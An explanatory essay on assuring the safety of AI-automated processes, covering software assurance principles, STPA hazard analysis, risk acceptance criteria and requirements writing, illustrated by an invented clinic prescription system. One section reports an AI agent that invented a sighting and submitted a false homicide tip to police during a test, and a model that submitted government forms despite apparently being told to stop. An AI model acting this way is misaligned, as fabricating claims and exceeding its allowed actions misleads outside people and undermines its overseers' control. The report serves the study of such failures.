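# Assuring the safety of processes automated with AI: what assurance means and how it is tested

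## What safety assurance means and why AI makes it harder

Safety assurance consists of the activities and resulting evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices, where faults can kill people and should be found before they cause accidents. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to automate whole processes or the decision-making step within them. Some of these processes are physical, such as driving a vehicle or moving a robot arm beside a worker. Others are digital, such as making decisions about documents or carrying out office tasks through an AI agent (a system that works over many steps by using tools and taking actions). In each case, someone has to judge whether people can rely on the result.

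### Terms

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the field, defines a process as a set of activities that turns inputs into outputs. In an AI-driven process, a trained model makes at least one of the decisions. The rest of the process relies on people, databases, ordinary software and written procedures, and a failure in any of them can hurt someone as badly as a failure in the model.

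A hazard is a state or event in the process that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes from an older international guide. No useful process has zero risk, so a "safe" process is one whose risk stays at or below a level that people accept in that setting. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives two of the reasons this level is hard to choose. People may tolerate a different amount of risk from an autonomous machine than from an ordinary one, and the new risks must be weighed against the old ones that the machine removes. The SACE method starts from an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" but does not supply one.

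Validation means checking that a system, as specified, would meet the real need. Verification means checking that the system, as built and operated, meets the specification. A system can pass either check and fail the other. Certification is an assessor's formal statement that something meets a stated standard or rule, and its value may be limited by the quality of that standard or rule. A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This definition follows a British defence standard. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), quotes the standard, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

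### One request, from input to consequence

In an invented example, a clinic group decides 200,000 repeat-prescription requests a year. An AI system reads each request and either approves it or refers it to a pharmacist. A dangerous approval is one that a pharmacist with the full record would have refused because of the risk of serious harm. The group wants fewer than 1 dangerous approval in 10,000 requests, or fewer than 20 a year. A dangerous approval counts toward this limit whether the model misclassified the request, the software fetched the wrong file, or a tired pharmacist approved a referred request without checking it properly.

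A 71-year-old woman with arthritis uses her clinic's app to request another month of naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Three weeks earlier, a hospital started her on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and posted a letter to the clinic, where a clerk scanned it into her file as an image. The clinic's software sends the AI system her request, medicines list, blood results and typed notes, but not the image. The AI system approves the request, and the software sends a prescription to a pharmacy, which dispenses it. She takes both drugs, which together raise the risk of serious bleeding, though she may finish the packet without bleeding and never learn of the risk.

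The hazard here is the active prescription for a medicine she should no longer take, and the harm would be the bleed. The AI system's approval was reasonable given its inputs, and graders who tested the model alone on the same incomplete file would mark it correct. The definition of a dangerous approval therefore mentions the full record, and assurance has to cover the process as well as the model. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the safety consultancy Adelard, likewise advises the British nuclear regulator to analyse the whole system, including its people, data and connected equipment, before the AI component.

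### Being safe and having grounds to say so

Assurance concerns what the clinic's managers are entitled to believe about its rate of dangerous approvals, which is separate from what the rate actually is. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim may be true even though nobody has such grounds, or false despite evidence that looks respectable. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, five times the target, pharmacists who re-examined 500 requests picked at random would still find no dangerous approvals almost four times in five, so a clean sample would be weak evidence that the clinic had met its target. A year without complaints would be even weaker evidence, because a patient could bleed without anyone connecting it to a prescription.

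Evidence can therefore be worth gathering even when it doesn't change the estimate, a point made explicit in the international vocabulary. If the pharmacists went on to examine 50,000 requests and again found nothing, their best guess would be the same, but they would have a far stronger reason to rely on it.

Kelly (2014) explains in *Software Certification* that the field talks about confidence because nobody can prove that software is safe as part of a whole system. He observes that some practitioners base their confidence on complying with standards, although there is no consensus among the standards. Others build an argument from scratch and ignore the experience recorded in the standards. He thinks sensible practitioners both comply with standards and build an argument.

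### How engineers assure conventional software

Aircraft, cars, railways and industrial plant each have their own software standards, with different terms and recommendations. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) identifies four principles common to these standards and a fifth that applies across all four, which together it calls the "4+1" principles. It illustrates each principle with a real system, usually one that went wrong.

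Engineers begin by writing safety requirements that address how the software could contribute to the system's hazards. They missed one for some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate. The software in these pumps read a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could get 100. A requirement that the pump deliver the correct dose would be true but of little use. Hawkins and colleagues want the requirement to name the specific failure in a form that someone can check.

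Engineers then have to preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. The designers of the Airbus A320 had a sound requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, must not deploy in the air. Their detailed design used measurements to decide whether the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to the right to counter an expected cross-wind that was in fact a tail-wind. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheels slid on the water without reaching the required speed. The software behaved as specified, and the aircraft did not brake. It left the runway and hit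 an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

Next, the software must satisfy its requirements, and engineers must show that it does. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Testing had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Since every technique has gaps, Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining testing, expert review and formal verification (mathematical proof about a program).

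Software can also behave dangerously in ways that nobody foresaw when writing its requirements, and engineers have to find and mitigate that behaviour. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot issued dangerous commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when the backup failed, the software went back to the broken accelerometer. Coding errors can also make software behave dangerously. A loss of precision in converting numbers contributed to a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

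The fifth principle is that confidence in the software should match its contribution to risk. The 777's primary flight computer alone controls the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection. The two systems fail independently enough that the engineers could accept less evidence for the software.

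The standards cover the five unevenly. They are strongest on showing that software meets its requirements. They are weaker on preserving intent, because an engineer can link a low-level requirement to a high-level one without recording why the first achieves the second. They are weakest on analysing hazards that arise inside the software.

### What changes when the software is learned

The clinic's AI system is software too, so the five principles apply to it. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also start from conventional assurance. They look for the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments about autonomous AI and propose extensions to existing methods, which they expect to partly close the gaps. Most of the difficulty arises because a learned model is trained rather than written by programmers like conventional software.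 The training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a body of examples, so an assessor has no line of code to trace back to a requirement.

The first difficulty is writing requirements that address the hazards. Some of the clinic's requirements are precise, such as referring every request for a drug on a fixed list. Others are hard to make precise, such as referring a request if the notes suggest that the patient's condition has changed. Adelard observes that if anyone could state the right output for every input, engineers could probably build the function without AI. The difference between what the clinic means and what it can write down is called the semantic gap. Without a complete specification, nobody can list every way the system could fail to meet it. Requirements that allow no errors do not help, because a model will get some inputs wrong. Adelard advises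 stating the range of inputs and the acceptable performance on them, with different levels for different kinds of error.

After the Warsaw accident, anyone could read the 12-ton and 72-knot conditions and see where they failed to capture what "on the ground" meant. In a learned system, the last stage of decomposition is the training data, which Adelard treats as the real specification. If the clinic trains its model on its pharmacists' past decisions, the data will include their hurried approvals and omit anything missing from the files. Adelard describes how a model meant to detect anomalies in X-ray images could instead learn to detect the hospital name printed on them, because most of the positive examples came from one place. Such a model would do well on test images from the same hospitals, and its weights contain no explicit condition, like the 72-knot one, that an assessor could read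 and question.

AI is harder to test than ordinary software, which testers can usually rely on to behave regularly. A dose calculator that is right at 10 mL and at 20 mL is very likely right at 15, and reading the code can settle it. Adelard argues that a model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so passes on two neighbouring cases are weak evidence about the cases between them. There are far too many possible patient records to test them all, and sampling is limited when failures are rare. Incomplete testing is an old problem, especially for autonomous systems, as Hawkins and colleagues conceded in setting out the principles. But with a learned system, testers can no longer fill the gaps by reading the design. Proof methods can still rule out crashes in the program that runs the model, but this does not prevent it from approving the wrong prescription.

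Hazardous behaviour is harder to find and remove in a learned model. Engineers working through the failures of each part of the 777's unit could have asked what a restart would do to the fault record, but a learned model has no such list of parts. It behaves unexpectedly more often on inputs that were scarce in its training data. Adelard points out that these include cases where other equipment has failed, which is often when people most need the safety function. A model that generates text can also produce a wrong answer that reads well. Engineers can usually repair a fault in conventional software without changing the rest, whereas retraining a model alters its behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce new errors. A clinic that retrains a model to catch one missed drug interaction therefore has to repeat all its tests. As a result, much of the mitigation comes from outside the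 model, through fixed rules, monitors and pharmacists.

Assurance also requires matching confidence to risk. Conventional standards grade software by criticality and recommend techniques for each grade. The Institution of Engineering and Technology found that the methods for building AI differ so much from those techniques that developers must fill the gap with other arguments, and that in 2024 there was no agreed body of knowledge about which arguments would suffice. Several AI standards have appeared since, but Adelard concluded in March 2026 that, in all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. It attributes this to the missing specification and the limits of testing, which affect what anyone can demonstrate more than how often a particular model errs. Even if the clinic's AI system made fewer mistakes than its pharmacists,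 there might still be too little evidence to justify the confidence that a reactor protection system needs.

The Sizewell B example suggests that weaker evidence about an AI system will do if independent protections catch its errors, because less of the risk then rests on it. Adelard expects the case for using AI to rest mainly on the wider system's ability to tolerate, detect and recover from failures, and accepts that AI may be justified where it removes more risk than it adds. Making protections independent is difficult. A rule that blocks naproxen for anyone on an anticoagulant would not have protected the woman in the example, because it would have searched the same medicines list as the AI system and missed the same letter.

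Developers therefore start with the whole process. They describe it, identify its hazards and decide how safe it must be, then write requirements, design tests and work out how many tests are enough. Next they add automatic checks on each output and arrangements for referring doubtful cases and stopping safely. Finally, they make the safety case, submit it to independent assessment and keep it valid after release. No one can say how much the assurance has established before this last stage.

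## Describing the process, its hazards and how safe it must be

The SACE guidance, which the University of York first issued in 2022 and revised in July 2026, divides the work before release into eight stages. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to:

1. define the operating context, meaning the stated range of inputs, users and conditions in which the process may run;
2. identify the hazardous scenarios that could arise in that context;
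3. write a safe operating concept, a description of how the whole system must behave to keep those scenarios acceptable;
4. turn the concept into safety requirements at each level of the design;
5. justify the design at each level;
6. find and manage any new failures that the design could introduce;
7. keep the system safe when it leaves its operating context;
8. verify that the system meets its requirements.

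Developers repeat these stages because a design choice can create a hazard that nobody listed at the start. SACE stops at release and leaves machine-learned components to a companion guide. Most of SACE's examples are vehicles, robots and an insulin pump, but *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also uses it as the basis for arguments about procedural systems such as drug discovery, so it can be used for prescriptions too.

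### The operating context

Developers begin by separating what the system will do on its own from what people will do. An office robot might deliver packages on its own but need a person to load them. The AI system in the invented clinic can only approve or refer requests, so it cannot refuse one, change a dose or start a new medicine.

Developers then list the conditions in which the system will operate. Assurance covers only the listed conditions, so a vague entry can include situations that nobody has analysed. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose developers list "walls" and "doors". The list must also specify the material, because some laser sensors cannot detect a transparent wall. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, the list must divide "people" into "adults" and "children". But too much detail soon produces more combinations of conditions than anyone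 can analyse.

For the clinic, "the patient's record" is as coarse an entry as "walls", because it covers both the typed notes and the scanned letters that the AI system never receives. The managers might restrict the process to adults who are not pregnant, and to medicines that a clinician has already authorised as repeats. They might also want to exclude anyone who has recently been in hospital, but they would need a reliable way to identify those patients. In the naproxen case, only the scanned letter recorded the hospital stay.

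Within these limits, developers describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events that the system may meet. Nobody can list them all for a busy street or a clinic, and no one will assess or plan for the ones they miss. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the list with data from real operation. The clinic could do this by replaying a few months of old requests and looking for any that fit no scenario.

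Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending the idea from vehicles to AI in general. She argues that people cannot evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model without a stated operating context, because it has too many possible uses, each with its own risks. If the clinic built its system on such a model, the developer's general test results would be little evidence that the system handles repeat prescriptions safely.

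### Finding the hazards

To find hazardous scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues break each operating scenario into steps and identify the points where the system chooses between actions. At each point they compare the real state of the world with the system's internal picture of it, then work out where each available action would lead. A robot that has not detected an object will carry on and hit it. A false detection can also be dangerous. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the driver behind may run into it. An insulin pump can correctly detect that a patient's blood sugar is rising and still leave the infusion rate unchanged. The written scenario therefore records the situation, the real state and the decision, but not the internal picture, which is only one possible cause of a hazardous decision.

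In one such scenario for the clinic, a hospital has started a patient on an anticoagulant, she requests naproxen, and the AI system approves the request. This is hazardous whether or not the system had the hospital's letter.

The SACE analysis concentrates on the machine's decisions and assumes that someone also examines the conventional parts of the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers machines, staff and management in a single model. Older methods mostly start from the failure of a part. That suits hardware, which wears out at measurable rates, but Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, because of its design. Accidents can also happen when nothing fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as planned. Designers had programmed the software to substitute another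 missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

STPA has four steps. Analysts begin with the losses that they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, puts "loss of life or serious injury to the patient" first, and the clinic can do the same. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe a state of the whole system that its managers can influence, without naming a component or a cause. "The AI system misreads the record" would break this rule, and it would also miss the naproxen case, in which the system misread nothing. The invented clinic settles on four hazards:

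- H1: A patient has an active prescription for a medicine that their full record shows to be dangerous for them.
- H2: A patient runs out of a medicine that they need.
- H3: A patient stays on a long-term medicine without the checks that it requires.
- H4: A patient holds enough of a medicine to take a dangerous overdose.

People can create H3 just by relying on the process. Before automation, a pharmacist who opened a file to renew one medicine would sometimes notice an overdue blood test for another. This was never a formal part of the job, so nobody included it in the description of what the AI system should do. Doctors see that the clinic has approved the request and assume that someone has looked at the file. Every approval might be correct when judged by itself while the blood tests become more overdue.

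The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the process and what information comes back. The AI system and the pharmacists control the patient's treatment by deciding on requests. The managers control both by choosing which medicines the AI system may handle and how many pharmacists work each shift. The information that comes back consists of requests, medicines lists, blood results, notes and letters. The diagram shows a gap even before anyone analyses a decision. If the woman on naproxen bleeds, a hospital will treat her and post another letter, which a clerk will scan into the same place as the last one.

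Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, found gaps of this kind when they applied STPA to clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the software that gives clinicians alerts and reminders. A team of three or four people managed thousands of rules, and no one was responsible for checking that a rule still worked after its release. The team learned of broken rules mainly when staff chose to report them, and it received no feedback from investigations that traced harm to a rule.

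In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. Thomas and colleagues give four ways: someone takes the action, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Here are examples for the clinic's approvals.

| How approval becomes unsafe | Example from the invented clinic | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
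| Provided | The AI system approves naproxen when a hospital has started the patient on an anticoagulant. | H1 |
| Not provided | The AI system refers a request for an epilepsy medicine when the patient has one day's tablets left and the pharmacists are three days behind. | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The AI system approves a second request for a strong painkiller before the first appears on the medicines list. | H4 |
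| Continued too long | The AI system authorises six months' supply of a medicine when the patient needs a blood test after one. | H3 |

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe one could still end in harm. The cause may be in the controller, the information it receives, the route by which its decision takes effect, or the process under control. In the naproxen case the cause is in the information, although everyone did their job and the software worked as designed. In another scenario, a pharmacist cancels the prescription an hour after the pharmacy has downloaded it. In a third, the clinic makes no mistake, but the patient still has an old packet of naproxen at home.

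In a 2025 MIT thesis on the partial automation of a Japanese high-speed railway, Wataru Suzuki found similar cases. A train could be ready to leave with an undetected passenger between its doors and the platform doors, even though every component was working.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They helped develop STPA, so their verdict needs outside support. In 2024, specialists from several aviation authorities and NASA reported both benefits and limitations after trying it on real systems, but Thomas co-authored that evaluation too. STPA also takes a lot of skilled labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that gives some of the work to a language model, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis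 and a report released with unresolved errors.

### The safe operating concept

The safe operating concept defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for how the whole system must behave. Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to describe behaviour that is visible from outside the system. For example, a car must keep far enough back to react if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers work out later what its brakes must do to meet this requirement.

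Leveson and Thomas get their first constraints by inverting the hazards. For the clinic, no patient may have an active prescription for a medicine that their full record shows to be dangerous, and no patient may run out of a needed medicine while waiting for a decision. Referring more requests catches more dangerous ones but lengthens the queue, so meeting one constraint can make the other harder to meet. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for when a hazard has occurred. If the clinic issues a dangerous prescription, it must find out and reach the patient before she is harmed.

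Some systems also need a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions for use when part of the system is not working. An insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's records might have to hold its infusion rate steady until the connection returns or a clinician steps in. If the clinic's feed of blood results failed, the AI system might approve only medicines that need no blood monitoring.

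### Rival criteria for "safe enough"

To define "sufficiently safe", the clinic needs an acceptance criterion, the level of risk at or below which it may use the process. Hazard analysis does not supply this criterion. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method that identifies states that could lead to harm, without estimating how often they will. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.2 Risk acceptance*, some regulators have very clear criteria, while in other cases developers may need a more ad hoc justification.

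In Britain the usual criterion is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator has to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Even if the clinic had already met its target, it would have to buy software that reads scanned letters if this would prevent several more dangerous approvals, unless the price was grossly disproportionate to that benefit. ALARP requires operators to keep looking for improvements, but it gives designers no figure to aim for, and people who value preventing an injury differently will stop at different points. It could also leave a high risk in place if every remedy were expensive. The Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with upper limits on risk. The limit for a member of the public is usually a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

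French railway engineers use a criterion called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "overall at least as good". Under it, a new system, including an automated one, must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing system. The criterion cannot be applied where no equivalent exists, and it allows a new system to be as risky as the old one even if that risk was too high.

Minimum endogenous mortality, a German criterion, sets a limit on risk without comparing the new system to an existing one. It starts from the death rate in the age group least likely to die, roughly ages 5 to 15. The European railway standard gives this rate as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, because each person is exposed to many such systems at once. The limit does not account for the system's benefits, and it is a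 poor guide where most of the harm is not fatal.

A German government ethics commission proposed positive risk balance for automated driving in 2017. Under this criterion, authorities may license a system only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, think this is necessary but not enough, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to construct. A new car on empty streets in good weather should not get credit for being safer than the average driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five.

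Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which one safety feature hides the harm done by another feature. A car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car even if its self-driving software makes it more dangerous than it would be with a human driver. Similarly, if the clinic introduced a new drug-interaction alert along with the AI system, the alert might account for the entire improvement, and the clinic could wrongly credit the AI system.

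A better average can also leave some people worse off. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians face more risk and may get nothing in return. GAMAB and positive risk balance share this weakness, since both let one group's gains offset another's losses. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk than before. Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to also judge automated cars in specific scenarios, which should help distribute the risk more fairly.

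The remaining option is to compare the system with a competent human. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three won a majority. People can apply the competent-human standard to a single decision, which is an advantage. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver that runs a red light and kills someone should still be blamed even if it has halved deaths overall, just as a perfect record would not excuse a human driver. But competent people differ, and a standard for single decisions does not set how many bad decisions are tolerable. The invented clinic already uses this standard to define a dangerous approval, but it needs another basis for setting an acceptable rate of dangerous approvals.

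### Deriving the clinic's target

The clinic group bases its safety target on its past performance. All the figures here are invented. Before automating, the group had pharmacists re-examine 20,000 old decisions against the full records, and they found 4 dangerous approvals. That is 2 in 10,000, or 40 a year across 200,000 requests. GAMAB would allow the new process to cause as many as 40 a year. The managers decided to halve that limit, partly because their baseline was uncertain and partly because a faulty update could affect every site at once, whereas pharmacists make mistakes separately. The new process must therefore cause fewer than 20 dangerous approvals a year, or 1 in 10,000 requests.

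Halving was a judgement, and the managers could have defended other figures. Koopman and Widen cite one proposal to deploy automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite research in which cars four or five times as safe might be tolerable, but only a hundredfold improvement would be broadly acceptable. Applied to the clinic's baseline, these improvements would give limits of 36 a year, 8 to 10 a year, and 2 every five years, respectively.

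The baseline is uncertain because it rests on a count of only 4. A 95% confidence interval for the pharmacists' true rate runs from about 11 to 102 dangerous approvals a year, so "half the human rate" could mean anything from 5 to 51 a year.

The true figure might well be at the upper end, perhaps because the reviewers had skipped some of the scanned letters. If pharmacists were making 100 dangerous approvals a year, half would be 50, and the existing target of 20 would require a fivefold improvement. A process that made 40 dangerous approvals a year would fail to meet that target, even though using it would prevent 60. The managers could reasonably accept 50 as the condition for starting and then use ALARP to reduce the number further. But if the baseline turned out to be 11, they could not reasonably keep the target of 20. A process that just met it would make almost twice as many dangerous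 approvals as the pharmacists had, while the clinic reported an improvement.

If no one had measured the pharmacists' performance, the clinic would have no basis for claiming to halve their rate of dangerous approvals. It should still sample their decisions before the AI system takes over, because later decisions won't show how the pharmacists performed. An absolute limit would be a weak substitute. If the group has 40,000 patients and 1 in 200 dangerous approvals is fatal, minimum endogenous mortality would permit 0.4 deaths a year. That corresponds to 80 dangerous approvals a year, twice the pharmacists' estimated rate.

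The new process could meet the target while increasing the risk to some patients. For example, 10 of the pharmacists' 40 dangerous approvals might have come from the 20,000 requests made by patients on anticoagulants, and 30 from everyone else. The new process might make 17 in the first group and 2 in the second. Its total of 19 would meet the target, but the risk to patients on anticoagulants would rise by 70%. On the same assumption about deaths, someone in that group who made 12 requests a year would face a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of dying from a dangerous approval, about five times the minimum endogenous mortality limit. The clinic therefore adds a condition that no identifiable group may do worse than it did under the pharmacists. Habli and colleagues would also involve the affected patients, or people who represent them, in decisions about such trade-offs.

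The target also covers only approvals. An AI system that referred every request would make no dangerous approvals of its own, but patients would run out of epilepsy tablets while the pharmacists worked through the queue. The managers need a separate limit on these delays.

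## Writing requirements when correct behaviour is hard to specify

The clinic's managers have a target of fewer than 1 dangerous approval in 10,000 requests, but a developer cannot work out what to build from that alone. Someone has to turn the target into safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the process, or a part of it, must or must not do. A requirement such as "refer the request if the patient seems to be getting frailer" is hard to make checkable, even though an experienced pharmacist may apply it several times a week.

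The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and what they write down. It arises partly because nobody writing requirements can foresee the full variety of patients, and partly because the writers know things they have never had to put into words. For example, a newly hired pharmacist would know, without being told, to query a repeat prescription request for a patient whose notes record his death. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge as greatest when a narrower component replaces a human decision-maker, because developers must then make explicit what people normally leave implicit.

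Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to specify. *Toward a public science of model behavior* gives the example of a conversation about mental health between an AI model and a vulnerable user. It is difficult to write down what the model should do, and even harder to determine reliably whether a particular reply did it.

### Specification and performance insufficiencies

Carmakers face this problem because a car with driver assistance can crash while every part of it is working. ISO 21448 (2022), their standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", distinguishes two causes of such crashes. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in what the developers decided the system should do, such as having no rule for a police officer who waves traffic through a red light. A performance insufficiency is a limit on how well the system can do what they decided, such as a camera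 that cannot pick out the officer against a low sun. Either one can go unnoticed for years, until the car encounters the conditions that trigger it.

In the naproxen case, nobody had required that hospital letters reach the AI system, so the process had a specification insufficiency. If a clerk had typed the letter into the notes and the AI system had overlooked it, that would have been a performance insufficiency.

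Performance insufficiencies and defective requirements need different repairs. Testers who compare a system with its written requirements can find performance insufficiencies, but they will pass a system that meets a defective requirement. Retraining the model would not help either, because the developers would train it to meet the same requirement.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that one of its AI agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have".

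The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the instructions, which barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making "destructive" submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website described no one. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

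The tip did little damage. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it on 18 July.

The agent had arguably done nothing on the list of forbidden actions, and it had kept personal data out of the form. On that reading, the cause was a specification insufficiency. But a false lead in a murder inquiry could be considered destructive, in which case the agent disobeyed an instruction and the insufficiency was in its performance. The specification is defective either way, because the word "destructive" supports both readings. Anthropic's provisional view is that the agent was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

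Anderson mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That wording suggests the model's instructions told it to stop there. If so, the requirement existed and the model failed to meet it, so better drafting would not have been enough.

Adding "do not submit forms" to the list would be a poor fix for the police tip. A search box is a form, so the agent could hardly use the web, and it could still tell the same story in a chat window. The developers presumably wanted the agent to send nothing that a person outside the test might act on. That requirement is closer to their intention, but it would take judgement for the agent to follow it and for a tester to decide whether the agent had.

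### Prohibitions, narrower tasks and examples

A list of outcomes that must never occur covers more cases than a list of forbidden actions, because it applies however the outcome comes about. The clinic can require that no patient ever has active prescriptions for both naproxen and an anticoagulant, without foreseeing the unread letter or the pharmacist's slip. Someone still has to think of the outcome, and the AI system may be unable to detect that it is about to cause one. A learned model also can't be guaranteed never to cause such an outcome, so the managers have to apply the ban to the whole process and set a permitted error rate for the model. They still need the separate limit on delays.

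A narrower task leaves less behaviour to specify. After the false tip and similar incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. An agent with no connection cannot contact the police, even if its instructions don't forbid it. However, those evaluations can no longer test how the agent behaves on live websites. The clinic might similarly begin with only 60 medicines and only patients whose prescriptions have not changed for a year. Pharmacists would handle the rest, including most of the difficult requests. The AI system would still need judgement within the narrower task, and the clinic would need a reliable way to identify requests that fall outside it.

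Developers can also specify behaviour by example. Pharmacists label several thousand past requests "approve" or "refer", and the training procedure finds a function that reproduces their labels. The labels can capture some of what the pharmacists know but cannot state, but they also capture the pharmacists' mistakes. The examples do not specify what should happen in cases unlike any of them. The model may also fit the examples for the wrong reason, like the X-ray model that learned the name of a hospital.

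Labelled examples also blur the distinction in ISO 21448 between specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies. Suppose the model approves an unsuitable drug for a patient with one kidney, and the examples include no such patient. Anyone who treats the data as the specification, as Adelard does, will call this a specification insufficiency, while an engineer with a written rule about kidney function will call it a performance insufficiency. Both would probably respond by collecting more examples.

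### Comparing the system with experts

Where nobody can write down the right answer, developers can ask experts to decide the same cases as the system and compare the decisions. The experts then serve as the test oracle, which is the means of judging whether a test output is right. Developers should report how often the experts disagree with one another, because a system cannot match all of them when they differ.

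Overall agreement is misleading when the important cases are rare. In the invented clinic's review of 20,000 old decisions, pharmacists found 4 dangerous approvals. Suppose a second team repeats the review and finds 5, including 3 of the original 4. The two teams agree on 19,997 decisions, or 99.985%, but on only 3 of the 6 approvals that at least one team flagged as dangerous.

This disagreement affects the target, which is half the human rate. The clinic's pharmacists were making 30 dangerous approvals a year if only those that both teams consider dangerous count, and 60 if those that either team considers dangerous count. The target could therefore be anything from 15 to 30 a year, before any allowance for the small sample. The managers should decide how to settle disputed cases before anyone tests the AI system, or they could later pick whichever rule lets it pass.

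Experts can also agree and be wrong. Both teams might miss a drug interaction that researchers described only last month. The comparison would then penalise an AI system that caught it.

### Formal rules and the safe following distance

For some parts of a task, developers can replace judgement with a formula. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did this for driving with a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted to define when an automated car is to blame for a collision, so that engineers could build one that never causes a collision. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance from the car in front.

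It assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car does not react for a short time and may even be accelerating, and then it brakes at a moderate rate that it can always achieve. The rear car must keep far enough back to stop without contact:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is t, its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and its minimum braking afterwards is b. The front car's maximum braking is c. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

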